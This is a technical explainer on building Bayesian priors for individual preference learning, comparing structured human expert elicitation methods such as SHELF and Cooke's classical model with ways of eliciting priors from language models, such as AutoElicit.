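# Using language model outputs as priors for inferring individual human preferences

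## What a prior does when a system learns one person's preferences

Preference learning is the branch of statistics and machine learning that estimates what people want from what they choose, rate or say. A preference learner is any algorithm that does this, such as one that ranks routes in a travel app or adapts an AI assistant's answers to the user. Every preference learner needs a starting assumption about the person. In Bayesian statistics, this assumption is a prior, a probability distribution over the person's possible preferences, set before they give any feedback. Statisticians usually build priors from other people's recorded choices or from expert judgement. Since 2024, some researchers have instead built them by asking large language models, in various ways, what a given person would probably want.

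The starting assumption matters because people answer few questions. In conjoint studies, where market researchers ask respondents to choose among hypothetical products, ten to twenty choices per person is common, according to *Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice Estimation* (Liu and Zhang, 2026). *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) allows an assistant only five questions. It gives the example of a physical therapist and a patient with no medical background who both ask how best to treat lower back pain. The therapist needs anatomical detail and treatment protocols, the patient needs plain instructions, and neither is likely to mention this unprompted. In the paper's test tasks, an answer could suit or fail to suit a user in 20 to 30 respects, and the average user cared about two to four of them, so five questions picked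 at random would mostly be about things the user didn't care about.

Until the first answer arrives, the learner can rely only on its prior, a stage called the cold start. New customers are the obvious case, but Bose and colleagues point out that it also recurs for people with a long history, because someone who likes rigorous derivations in mathematics may want intuitive explanations in biology.

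### From features to choices

Most of the work in this field describes each option by a list of features and each person by a list of weights, one per feature. The utility of an option is the weighted sum:

u = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ

Here the x's are the option's features and the β's are the person's weights. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (Handa, Gal and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to recommend news articles, with features such as whether an article discusses science. The weight on that feature is large and positive for a reader who leans towards science stories, and negative for one who avoids them. Learning a reader's preferences means estimating these weights.

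People do not choose the highest-utility option every time, so the model needs a step from utilities to probabilities. The usual one is the multinomial logit. With m options on offer, the probability that the person picks option j is

P(j) = exp(uⱼ) / [exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(uₘ)]

Suppose a traveller's weights are −0.05 per franc and −0.03 per minute. A train that costs 40 francs and takes 120 minutes has a utility of −5.6. A car journey at 60 francs and 90 minutes has a utility of −5.7, and a fast magnetic train at 70 francs and 60 minutes has a utility of −5.3. The formula gives a 41% probability that the traveller chooses the fast train, 31% for the ordinary train and 28% for the car. The ratio of the two weights shows that this traveller would pay 0.6 francs to save a minute, or 36 francs to save an hour.

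When there are only two options, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, as *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (2025) sets out. The probability of choosing a over b is then 1 / (1 + exp(−(uₐ − u_b))), which depends only on the difference in utility. The two trains differ by 0.3, so the traveller chooses the fast one 57% of the time. If all the weights were ten times as large, the traveller would rank every option the same way but choose the fast train 95% of the time. The size of the weights therefore reflects how consistently a person follows the ranking, and a learner can badly misestimate it even after inferring the ranking correctly.

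### Centre and strength

Bayes' rule determines how an answer changes the learner's beliefs about the weights:

posterior ∝ likelihood × prior

The learner multiplies the prior probability of each candidate set of weights by its likelihood, which is the probability those weights assign to the choice the person made. It then rescales the results to sum to one, giving the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next question. Handa and colleagues approximate this with a sample of candidate weight vectors. After each answer, they draw a new sample from the current one, favoring candidates that made the answer more likely.

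A prior has a centre, which is its best guess, and a strength, which is how many real answers that guess counts for when the learner combines it with feedback. The two are easy to tell apart when the learner is estimating a single unknown, such as how often a user would say yes to a short answer in place of a long one. The standard prior for an unknown rate is the Beta distribution, Beta(a, b), whose mean is a/(a + b). To update it, the learner adds one to a for each yes and one to b for each no. *Discrete Bayesian Inference as a Structure of Paths* gives the common reading of a and b as pseudo-counts, as if the learner had already collected a yes answers and b no answers.

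Beta(8, 2) and Beta(0.8, 0.2) both have a mean of 80%, but Beta(8, 2) counts for ten answers and Beta(0.8, 0.2) for one. If the user then answers yes once and no four times, Beta(8, 2) becomes Beta(9, 6), with a mean of 60%, and Beta(0.8, 0.2) becomes Beta(1.8, 4.2), with a mean of 30%. Learners that started with these two priors would now treat the user differently.

Which prior gives the more accurate estimate depends on the user. If someone prefers short answers three times in four, those five answers were unrepresentative by chance, and the strong prior correctly limited their effect on the estimate. If someone wants a short answer only one time in five, the strong prior slows the correction. At that rate of yes answers, the estimate takes ten answers to fall to one half with the strong prior, but only one with the weak prior. Few people will answer ten questions to correct a guess about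 their preferences.

With utility weights the arithmetic is less tidy. The usual prior there is a normal distribution, with a mean for each weight and a variance that describes how far the person may plausibly lie from that mean. Liu and Zhang give the update for the simplest version, in which people supply numerical ratings with normally distributed noise. The posterior mean is a weighted average:

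posterior mean = (1 − B) × estimate from the person's own answers + B × prior mean

For a single weight and n equally informative answers, B equals σ² / (σ² + nτ²), where σ² is the noise variance of one answer and τ² is the variance of the prior. The prior therefore counts for as much as σ²/τ² answers. Halving its standard deviation makes it count for four times as many, so a modestly overconfident prior can take many more answers to outweigh. The formula holds only approximately when the answers are choices rather than ratings. Medical statisticians call the same quantity the prior effective sample size, and *Uptake of Bayesian robust information borrowing in Phase II clinical trials* reports that different ways of calculating it can disagree for models more complicated than the Beta case.

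### Where priors come from

With no information about the person, an analyst can use an uninformed prior. For utility weights, this is normally a distribution centred on zero, which makes each feature as likely to attract the person as to repel them. *Prior knowledge elicitation* (Mikkola, Martin and colleagues, 2021) advises against priors so wide that they are practically flat. An analyst might choose one to assume as little as possible, but it causes problems in the inference that follows.

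When records of other people's choices exist, the standard tool is the hierarchical Bayes model, which Liu and Zhang trace to the 1996 marketing paper *Hierarchical Bayes Conjoint Analysis*. One level of the model describes how a person chooses given their weights, typically with a multinomial logit. The other describes how weights vary from person to person, typically with a normal distribution whose mean and covariance are unknown. A computer estimates both levels together by alternating between two steps many thousands of times: it draws plausible weights for each person, given the population distribution and that person's choices, and then redraws the population's mean and covariance, given everyone's weights. A person's estimated weights are close to the population mean when their choices reveal little, and move toward the values that best fit those choices as they reveal more. For a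 newcomer, the fitted population distribution serves as a population prior.

Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch (2005), in *Hierarchical Bayes Models*, analyze a survey in which 946 customers of a regional bank each made 13 to 17 choices between pairs of credit cards. The model had 14 weights, too many to estimate separately for each customer from so few choices. On average, customers marked a card down by 3.6 units of utility if it came from an out-of-state bank. But the standard deviation across customers was about 3.7, which implies that roughly one in six did not mind or even preferred such a card. A population prior includes both the average and the spread. The spread is as useful as the average because it limits how firmly the learner should expect a new customer to be typical. Even with this spread, Liu and Zhang note that when individual histories are short, the population can dominate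 and distort the estimates for atypical customers.

Expert judgement is the remaining traditional source. An analyst questions someone who knows the subject and turns the answers into a distribution, ideally following a structured protocol such as SHELF. Research on this method goes back to the 1960s, but Mikkola and colleagues find that still only a tiny fraction of the people who build probabilistic models use its tools.

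### A prior without choice data

A new product or service has no earlier customers to learn from, and it may not be worth convening experts for every question an app might need to ask. *Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) starts from this problem. Without a choice dataset for the task, the learner has to use an uninformed prior, and its early recommendations are worse as a result. Language models have been trained on a great deal of text about how people weigh price against time, or range against running costs, and an analyst can consult one in seconds about a task that nobody has surveyed.

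A language model also accepts descriptions in ordinary words. One of the travellers in the data that Arcanjo and colleagues used is a 63-year-old Londoner with a driving licence, a car in the household and a pass for free public transport. Most people could make a sensible guess about how he gets around, but a hierarchical model could do so only if its records included enough people with his kind of pass. A plausible guess about 63-year-old Londoners may be wrong about this one, and text about choices may not match the choices people actually make. But when there are too few records of people with such a pass, the alternative is a prior centred on zero.

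Developers commonly tune an AI assistant with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score the preferred ones higher, and further training pushes the assistant towards high-scoring responses. Developers usually fit the reward model to these comparisons using the Bradley–Terry model, with one reward function for everybody. If one user prefers formal replies and another prefers casual ones, the shared function gives the two styles about the same score and suits neither user, as *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) illustrates.

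One remedy is to give each user their own weights over features that all users share. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) does this, as do Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025). The reward is then a utility in the sense above, with responses as the options, and fitting it to a new user raises the same cold-start problem. Shenfeld and colleagues report that 10 to 20 comparisons are enough to find a user's weights, and that real users preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's default ones 67% of the time.

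It is less clear how much of such a gain comes from the individual's own answers. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted a reward model to 140 people's recorded choices between chatbot responses, then tried to adapt it to 60 people it had never seen. With five comparisons from each new person, the model predicted their other choices 1.2 percentage points less accurately than if it had treated them as average. More comparisons, up to 50, removed the loss but never produced a gain, so nearly all of the model's accuracy for these people came from its starting point. The method can find personal preferences, since accuracy rose from 54% to 83% when the researchers planted an artificial preference in another dataset. Real differences between people may be weaker than the planted one, or may take a form that this kind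 of model cannot express.

### How to score a prior

Researchers usually test a prior by hiding some of a person's real choices and predicting them. Accuracy is the share of hidden choices where the person picked the option with the highest predicted probability. It is easy to understand, but it ignores how confident the prediction was.

Log-loss takes confidence into account. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the learner gave to the option actually chosen, averaged over all the hidden choices, and lower is better. The loss on a single choice is 0.11 if the learner gave the chosen option a probability of 90%, 0.69 at 50%, 2.3 at 10% and 4.6 at 1%. Giving every option equal probability scores 0.69 with two options and 1.10 with three, so these figures are useful benchmarks for a learner with no information.

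Accuracy and log-loss can rank priors differently. On the credit-card choices from the bank survey, Arcanjo and colleagues found that one existing method of eliciting priors from a language model predicted 66% of choices correctly before any feedback, against 51% for an uninformed prior, but its log-loss was worse, at 0.76 against 0.69. The elicited prior ranked the options correctly more often but was overconfident when it was wrong. On a Swiss travel survey, the uninformed prior predicted 26% of choices correctly, against 35% for random guessing, because averaging over weights centred on zero favours options with extreme features. Its log-loss of 1.09 correctly indicated that it was close to uninformative.

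Both measures are averages over people, so a prior taken from a language model might score well and still be confidently wrong about a minority whose tastes differ from those usually attributed to people like them. An evaluation of such a prior therefore needs to establish how good its best guess is before the person has answered any questions, whether the stated uncertainty around that guess is the right size, which people it misdescribes, and how many answers those people must give before their own feedback outweighs the prior.

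## How probability distributions are elicited from human experts

An expert who has never met a traveller may have a fair idea of what travellers will pay to save an hour. Elicitation uses structured questions to turn such a belief into a probability distribution, and it is common in some fields. *Proposal for a Five-Step Method to Elicit Expert Judgment* cites a finding that 57% of decision models in health economics included at least one quantity elicited from experts. The main difficulty is that people give different numbers depending on how they are asked.

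One of the leading methods is the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a package of documents, templates and software that the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley first released in 2008. They wrote it for groups of experts, but it also works with one. In *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, O'Hagan (2019) explains the steps using a 2014 workshop for the UK Department of Health, in which five experts judged how common long-term illnesses would be among people aged 85 and over in 2035.

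### Anchoring and overconfidence

Much of SHELF responds to two errors that *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes. One is anchoring, in which a number seen earlier pulls a later judgement towards it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects, asked whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African was higher or lower than the number it showed, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among subjects who had seen the number 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

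People can also anchor on their own partial calculations. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate a product whose correct value is 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250 for 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for the same numbers in ascending order, presumably because the students multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated.

O'Hagan found anchoring in probability judgements too, among people attending his courses. About 90 of them judged the probability that the 2011 census had counted more than 8 million Muslims in England and Wales, and then the probability that it had counted more than 2 million. About 90 others answered in the opposite order. Those who started with 8 million gave higher average probabilities on both questions, and the pattern held across ten courses with a single reversal. An analyst who asks an expert how likely a traveller is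 to pay more than 50 francs an hour therefore influences the answer by naming that figure. Users who see a system's guess about their tastes before answering may be anchored in the same way.

The other error is overprecision, a form of overconfidence in which people give ranges that are too narrow. Tversky and Kahneman reviewed studies in which people stated a 1st and a 99th percentile for many quantities. About 2% of the true values should have fallen outside these limits, but in most of the studies about 30% did. Tversky and Kahneman attributed this partly to anchoring, in which people start from their best estimate and do not move far enough from it.

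To test the explanation, they asked one group for either the 10th or the 90th percentile of 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking. A second group saw the first group's median answers and judged the odds that the true value was above each 10th percentile or below each 90th. The two questions are mathematically equivalent, so consistent beliefs would have given odds of 9 to 1, but the second group's median was 3 to 1. The first group was overconfident, since events it had implicitly rated at 10% happened 24% of the time. The second group was too cautious, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time.

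O'Hagan cautions that researchers in this literature may unconsciously pick quantities with surprising values, because those make more interesting questions. If so, some of the low hit rates reflect the choice of questions rather than a fault in the people answering.

### Evidence, training and private judgement

Before anyone gives a number in a SHELF elicitation, the organisers recruit around four to eight experts and assemble an evidence dossier, a single document with the most relevant data. The experts read a draft and add whatever is missing. The dossier is meant to counter the availability heuristic, the habit of judging things more probable when examples come easily to mind. Without it, experts tend to rely on recent evidence and on studies they worked on themselves.

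The dossier can also counter experts' wishful thinking. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (Dallow, Best and Montague, 2017) describes the use of SHELF for more than 30 studies at the drug company GSK in 2015 and 2016. Experts on a new drug often belonged to its project team, and some gave the effect they wanted to see instead of the one they expected. Dallow and colleagues suggest showing them how often other drugs at the same stage have succeeded.

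Next the experts agree on an exact definition of the quantity, so that they all answer the same question. "Value of time", for example, could refer to a commute or a holiday, and to time on the train or time from door to door. The experts also practise on an unrelated quantity. This training matters because written instructions alone can fail. When the European Food Safety Authority first tried to elicit distributions remotely, it emailed detailed instructions, and the answers showed that experts had either not read them or not understood them.

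Each expert then makes judgements in private. If they discussed the question first, junior experts might defer to senior ones, and the first number mentioned would anchor the others' estimates. The facilitator supplies no numbers and begins by asking for the lowest and highest plausible values. Starting at the extremes is meant to make experts consider the whole range before they settle on a best guess. To test the limits, the facilitator asks the experts to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside them. An expert who would believe the report should widen the range.

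### Quartiles, tertiles and roulette

In the quartile method, the expert next gives a median, a value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. The expert then splits each half into two equally likely parts, at a lower quartile (25% chance that the truth is below it) and an upper quartile (25% chance that the truth is above it). The tertile method replaces the two quartiles with two values that divide the range into three equally likely parts.

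SHELF avoids building the distribution on a 95% range because people seem unable to tell 95% from "almost certain". O'Hagan asked people on a course how long a taxi journey to Heathrow might take on a Friday evening. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident the journey would not exceed, and others a time they were almost sure it would not exceed. The average answer in both groups was about 90 minutes. Judging whether two ranges are equally likely avoids this problem because it does not require a feel for small probabilities.

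In the roulette method, the facilitator divides the plausible range into about ten bins, and the expert places chips in them to build a histogram. In *Dietary reference values for sodium*, each expert had 20 chips worth 5% each, so four chips in a bin meant a 20% probability that the true value lay there.

SHELF's guidance recommends eliciting quartiles or tertiles over having experts place chips in bins, because experts may arrange the chips into a pleasing shape without thinking about the probabilities, and because people tend to spread probability too evenly over whatever categories they see. O'Hagan also asked the people who had judged the taxi journey how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. People who saw one bin for "less than 60" gave it 7.7% on average, while people who saw the same range split into two bins gave them 10.4% in total. The sample was small, but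 the result fits an older finding that the probabilities people assign to possible reasons for a car not starting depend on how the experimenter groups those reasons.

GSK, by contrast, came to prefer roulette for individual judgements. Dallow and colleagues began with quartiles there, but some experts understood them so poorly that their fitted distributions were U-shaped, with the most probability at the extremes. Training helped but did not remove the problem. The best format may depend on the experts, since roulette's bias towards evenness does less damage than an answer the expert did not mean.

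### Fitting a distribution and showing it to the expert

A few numbers do not define a whole distribution, so the facilitator fits a standard curve to them. Suppose an expert gives quartiles of 20, 30 and 45 francs an hour for a traveller's value of time. The upper quartile is further from the median than the lower one, and a negative value would make little sense. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a normal distribution, is suitable because it is skewed to the right and excludes negative values. A normal distribution fitted to the same quartiles would put about 5% of its probability below zero.

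The median of 30 fixes the centre. The quartiles of any normal distribution lie 0.674 standard deviations from its mean, so the standard deviation on the log scale is

s = ln(45/30) / 0.674 ≈ 0.60

The lower quartile gives the same answer, because 30/20 equals 45/30. The central 95% of the distribution runs from 30 × exp(−1.96 × 0.60) to 30 × exp(1.96 × 0.60), or about 9 to 97 francs.

The figures 9 and 97 follow from the expert's quartiles and the analyst's choice of a lognormal, so the facilitator shows them to the expert and asks whether they look right. An expert who finds the upper figure too high might revise the quartiles to 22, 30 and 41. The log standard deviation then drops to 0.46 and the 95% range shrinks to about 12 to 74 francs, so changing the quartiles by a few francs lowers the upper limit by more than 20. The revision also makes the prior stronger. If the learner works with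 the logarithm of the value and the noise is normal, the revised prior is equivalent to about 1.7 times as many answers as the original.

An expert's three quartiles seldom fit a lognormal exactly, because a lognormal has only two adjustable parameters. The software therefore usually fits the distribution by least squares, and the result may differ slightly from all three quartiles.

### The group's judgement

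Once everyone has finished, the facilitator displays the individual distributions and asks the experts to explain their differences using evidence in the dossier. Discussion lets the experts learn from one another, but a forceful person can dominate it, and a group that wants to agree may become more certain than its evidence warrants (called groupthink). The facilitator therefore encourages quieter members to speak and stops people from repeating an argument to give it more weight.

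Experts rarely end up with identical beliefs, and SHELF does not require them to. Instead, they consider what a rational impartial observer (RIO) might reasonably believe after seeing all the individual judgements and hearing the discussion. RIO would not fully agree with any of the experts but would find some arguments stronger than others. Experts can describe RIO's beliefs without giving up their own, and the result represents the view of a specific, though imaginary, person.

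In the group round, the facilitator often changes the format by choosing three values and asking what probability a rational impartial observer (RIO) would give to the true value being below each. Offering these values in the private round would have anchored the experts' judgments, but by the group round they have already heard many numbers. The new format also discourages them from haggling over a compromise between their medians.

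O'Hagan reports that, in his experience, groups have always reached agreement on RIO's distribution. Some of Dallow and colleagues' groups did not, either because experts could not set their own views aside or because they had valid and fundamental disagreements. In those cases GSK elicited two or more priors and gave its investment boards the reasons for each, whereas a single averaged prior would have hidden the disagreement.

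The facilitator then fits a final distribution and checks its implications with the group. In the 2014 workshop, the experts judging the percentage change in the rate of long-term illness rejected the first curve because it was symmetric. They accepted a shifted lognormal after hearing that it ruled out any fall of more than 2%, which they thought unlikely enough to ignore.

A written record lets outsiders decide whether to trust the result. It covers the evidence, the judgements and the reasons, without attributing remarks to individuals. The 2014 record lacks the reasons for one judgement. The group gave a probability of 20% to a rise of more than 4%, although only one expert had privately put it below 25%. O'Hagan says that he questioned the figure and that the experts had reasons for it, but nobody wrote them down. He concedes that a reader would rightly wonder whether the judgement was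 defensible.

### How well the countermeasures work

The reasoning behind these steps is plausible, but the experimental support is uneven. *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Collins and colleagues, 2020) tested the rule of asking for limits first. Across three online experiments, 550 people estimated percentages, such as the share of an adult's bones that are in the head. Some gave a best estimate first, while others gave a lowest value, a highest value and their confidence in that range before their best estimate.

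The order had no significant effect on the width of the ranges. When Mandel and colleagues rescaled all the ranges to a stated confidence of 80%, the ranges contained the true value 65%, 67% and 62% of the time in the three experiments, again with no significant effect of order. Best estimates were significantly more accurate in only one of nine comparisons. Mandel and colleagues also cite one earlier experiment that found no effect of order on hit rates and another in which giving the best estimate first improved calibration.

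These participants were members of the public who had no dossier and no facilitator to challenge their limits, so the experiments test the order of questions, not SHELF as a whole. SHELF also normally fits the distribution without the plausible limits. Still, asking for limits first does not seem to help much by itself.

Using quartiles has somewhat better support. Mandel and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Budescu and Du in which 90% intervals were too narrow, 70% intervals were about right and 50% intervals were too wide. The range between the lower and upper quartiles is a 50% interval. If the finding carries over, a distribution fitted to quartiles will tend to understate how much the expert knows, and feedback will override the resulting prior sooner than it should.

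Researchers disagree about whether filling in a whole distribution makes people less overconfident. Haran, Moore and Morewedge had participants judge the probability of every interval across the range of possible answers, much as in the roulette method. In three experiments, this produced wider and better calibrated ranges than asking for a confidence interval directly. Hu and Simmons (2023), in *Does Constructing a Belief Distribution Truly Reduce Overconfidence?*, suspected that the format caused the improvement, because a person who sees eight intervals may feel obliged to put some probability on each, including those they consider impossible.

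Hu and Simmons tested whether filling in a probability distribution changes people's confidence in their predictions. Participants predicted the results of American football games or the preferences of other participants, and a randomly chosen group also filled in a distribution. Everyone then rated how likely their prediction was to be right or close to right. In ten preregistered studies, filling in a distribution sometimes made no difference but usually raised confidence, apparently because it reinforced what people already believed. The studies measured confidence in a best guess, so the distributions themselves may still have been wide enough, but the result weakens the claim that considering every outcome makes people less confident.

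*Testing the effectiveness of debiasing techniques to reduce overprecision*, by Ferretti, Montibeller and von Winterfeldt, compares several remedies in two experiments with general knowledge questions. Asking people to consider hypothetical bets, or to argue against their own estimates, had little effect. Automatically stretching the initial range and then eliciting the distribution again worked better. Giving people a wider range to react to seems more effective than asking them to think harder about the one they have.

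Nobody has tested a complete elicitation protocol in a proper trial. According to O'Hagan, a proper trial would need many genuine experts, random assignment to different protocols, and enough questions from the experts' own field whose answers later become known. He considers this a neglected area of research.

### Cooke's classical model and Delphi

Roger Cooke's classical model, set out in the late 1980s, addresses overconfidence by measuring it. Alongside the quantities of interest, experts answer seed questions whose answers the analyst knows but they don't. The experts don't need to meet, because the analyst combines their distributions with a formula that gives more weight to those who did well on the seed questions.

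Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, set out the calculation. The weight of expert i is proportional to

Cᵢ × Iᵢ × αᵢ

Here C is a calibration score, I rewards narrow distributions, and α is 0 for experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff and 1 for the rest. After rescaling the weights to sum to one, the analyst averages the experts' distributions:

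f(θ) = w₁f₁(θ) + w₂f₂(θ) + … + wₙfₙ(θ)

The calibration score compares where the true answers fell with where they should have fallen. If an expert gives quartiles for ten seed questions, about a quarter of the true values should lie in each of the four ranges created by the quartiles. The score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would depart from this pattern at least as far by chance. An expert with 3, 2, 2 and 3 true values in the four ranges scores about 0.94 on the usual chi-squared approximation. An expert with 4, 1, 1 and 4 has only two true values between the first and third quartiles, instead of the expected five, and scores about 0.28.

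A perfectly calibrated expert would thus do as badly as the second one more than a quarter of the time, so ten questions measure calibration only roughly. Williams and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a difference of 0.1 between calibrations would take 1,546 judgements. The seed questions must also resemble the real ones, or good performance on them will not predict much.

The Delphi method is a compromise between group discussion and mathematical pooling. Experts give their judgements in two or more rounds, and between rounds they see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers. The analyst then pools the final distributions, often with equal weights. Anonymity protects junior experts and removes the pressure to agree, but it limits how much the experts can learn from one another's reasons.

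Delphi and the classical model also share a problem with averaging. If one expert is sure that a traveller values an hour at about 20 francs and another is sure of 60, the average of their distributions has two peaks and gives 40 francs almost no probability, which may match nobody's view. Such a prior could be sensible for a preference learner if travellers really do come in two types, but it is misleading if one of the experts is simply wrong.

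### A direct comparison

Williams and colleagues compared SHELF and the classical model while planning a trial of a new diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. Three medical experts each privately gave limits, a median and quartiles for ten seed questions about rates of the disease and its diagnosis. They then met and answered the same questions again as a group under SHELF. For the classical model, Williams and colleagues predicted each answer with weights calculated from the other nine questions.

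They scored every distribution by the squared error of its median, a logarithmic score (the counterpart of log-loss for continuous quantities), and a quadratic score, which also rewards high probability density on the true answer. Lower is better for the first two, and higher for the third.

| Source of the distribution | Squared error of median | Logarithmic score | Quadratic score |
|---|---|---|---|
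| SHELF | 18.8 | 34.9 | 0.64 |
| Classical model | 14.7 | 36.3 | 0.50 |
| Equal weights | 26.6 | 37.3 | 0.51 |
| Expert 3 | 24.7 | 40.2 | 0.29 |
| Expert 2 | 26.9 | 45.9 | 0.19 |
| Expert 1 | 2,939.8 | 48.5 | 0.18 |

The classical model gave the most accurate medians, and SHELF scored best on the distribution as a whole. Both beat every individual expert on all three measures. A plain average did almost as well as the classical model on two of those measures. Expert 3 alone, however, had slightly more accurate medians than the average.

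SHELF had an advantage in this comparison because the experts were considering the questions for a second time. They had worked alone in the private round and later said that the explanations at the meeting were useful, so some of SHELF's lead may come from clearer questions rather than the group's deliberation. SHELF also produced narrower distributions, which could have been a sign of groupthink, but its good logarithmic score suggests that most of the extra certainty was justified on these questions. One panel of three people answering ten questions does not establish a general ranking.

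The classical model's weights were also sensitive to the choice of questions. With all ten questions, the three experts received weights of 0, 0.52 and 0.48, which excluded Expert 1. Expert 1's errors came mostly from four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages. Without those four, Expert 1 would have had the largest weight, 0.45, compared with 0.26 and 0.29 for the other two.

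### What these methods demand of any source of priors

Experience with human experts suggests that an analyst should ask any source about quantities it can reason about. This includes language models, and researchers have already used SHELF with some of them. Few experts could say whether a traveller's weight on price is −0.05 or −0.10 per franc, because that number has meaning only inside the choice model. Mikkola and colleagues consider this difficulty common in the social sciences. It is much easier to estimate the value of the traveller's time in francs per hour. However, that value fixes only the ratio of the weights on time and price, so the analyst must also ask how consistently the traveller picks the better option.

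O'Hagan calls this kind of rephrasing elaboration. In the 2014 workshop, the Department of Health wanted the number of long-term illnesses in 2035. He broke it down into the current rate, the change in the rate and the future population, and elicited only the change, since good data existed for the other two. Elaboration can also yield independent quantities, which helps because separate distributions for two weights do not show how the weights vary together. O'Hagan distrusts the standard methods for eliciting this dependence when there are more than four or five quantities. Choice models often have more weights than that, and the bank survey's model had 14.

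The source should also state its evidence, so that an analyst can tell whether a confident prior for a Swiss commuter comes from surveys of Swiss commuters or from a general impression of wealthy Europeans. The analyst also needs to know whether the prior draws on the same choices that will later serve as feedback, because the learner would then count those choices twice.

When a prior combines several judgements, they need to be independent. If n judges make equally large errors and each pair of errors has correlation r, their average is as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges. Williams and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Wilson in which 93% of the studies examined had correlations between experts of 0.67 or higher. At 0.67, the average of five experts is about as accurate as that of 1.4 independent ones, and adding more experts never raises that number above 1.5. Close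 agreement among many judges may therefore be weak evidence that they are accurate.

Feedback is needed because an expert who has supplied a few numbers may not agree with the curve an analyst fits to them. The expert should see what the resulting prior implies for particular choices or extreme values and have a chance to revise it.

The last step is to check the elicited distributions against known answers, since neither a careful procedure nor a confident source guarantees calibration. Human elicitation is often weakest at this step because it usually concerns quantities that nobody will observe for years. Preferences are easier to check when some people's choices have already been recorded. The analyst can hide those choices, elicit a prior for each person, and count how often the truth falls inside the stated ranges. A choice survey can supply thousands of these checks, which matters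 because ten would be too few.

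## Asking a language model for preference weights directly

The simplest way to get a prior from a language model is to describe the task, add any facts about the person, and ask for the weights. This is as awkward with a language model as with a human expert, because people rarely write about their preferences as weights. Some researchers have asked for weights anyway, in many different wordings, while others have asked for something easier, such as an amount of money or a ranking. The choice of question determines which of the model's mistakes can affect the prior.

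### A hundred wordings of one question

In *AutoElicit*, Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi (2025) ask a language model for the weights themselves. They developed the method for medical prediction. Their main case is detecting urinary tract infections in people with dementia from home sensors, where each confirmed label requires a urine sample and a clinician's judgement. Their statistical model is a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability in the same way as the two-option choice model, so the method can also be applied to choices.

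A researcher writes one description of the role the language model should play and one of the task. A language model rephrases each of them ten times, and pairing every role with every task description gives 100 prompts. Each prompt lists the features and asks for the mean and standard deviation of a normal prior on each feature's weight. It explains that a positive mean indicates a positive correlation with the outcome and that a smaller standard deviation indicates more confidence. AutoElicit then combines the 100 answers for each weight into a mixture, which is a weighted average of the 100 normal curves:

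p(β) = π₁N(β; μ₁, σ₁²) + … + π₁₀₀N(β; μ₁₀₀, σ₁₀₀²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation from each prompt, and the π's are random shares that sum to one and are equal on average.

The variance of a mixture is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual means. Suppose half the prompts return a mean of 0.5, the other half return −0.5, and all give a standard deviation of 0.1. The mixture then has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of about 0.51, with two peaks and little probability between them. For one feature in a breast cancer dataset, GPT-3.5-turbo's answers similarly formed two separate peaks. A single prompt would not have revealed both peaks, which may reflect uncertainty about the direction of the effect.

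If all the wordings produce nearly the same answer, the mixture is about as narrow as each answer alone. Treating the answers as 100 independent measurements would make the prior falsely narrower. However, all the answers come from one model, so the mixture can show sensitivity to wording but not an error that every wording shares. The prior also depends on the standard deviations the model outputs, which can be small even when the prompt contains almost no information.

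AutoElicit normally produces one prior per task and uses it for everybody, but its prompts can include additional facts. When Capstick and colleagues added a few sentences noting, for example, that people with an infection wake more often at night, the weights on the three relevant features increased. Arcanjo and colleagues used this to adapt AutoElicit to choice surveys, as a comparison for their own method. They put each person's description into all 100 prompts and replaced each resulting mixture with a single normal distribution of the same mean and variance.

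In this version, AutoElicit does not ask the language model about constant terms, which in a travel survey represent how much someone likes trains or cars apart from their speed and cost. These terms keep a fixed prior centred on zero, so a profile that strongly suggested a love of trains could not change that prior. Each user's prior also takes 100 calls to the language model. One set of calls to GPT-4-turbo cost Capstick and colleagues $1.26 on average, which is trivial for a medical study but would total about $1.26 million for an app with a million users.

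It is also unclear how well the stated weights match the model's own predictions. Capstick and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo random feature values, asked it to predict the outcomes, and fitted a linear model to its predictions to recover the weights they implied. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1, the implied and stated weights differed by 0.15 to 0.39 across five medical datasets, and the implied weights were often close to zero. The researchers suspect that the model has useful knowledge but fails to apply it when predicting. The stated weights may also be more definite than the model's knowledge justifies.

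Finally, the language model may have been trained on the data that the learner will later use as feedback. GPT-3.5-turbo could reproduce the opening rows of two of the public medical datasets exactly, though it could not complete random rows from the rest. Capstick and colleagues think this had little effect, because their prompts contain no data and the priors also helped on the private infection records. A related risk with choice surveys is that a model may have been trained on published estimates from a well-known survey. A prior that draws on those estimates would look better in a test on that survey than for a new product.

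### Asking for money instead of weights

The alternative to asking for weights directly is what O'Hagan calls elaboration. In their Agentic-Priors method, Arcanjo and colleagues ask about trade-offs in ordinary units and convert the answers into weights.

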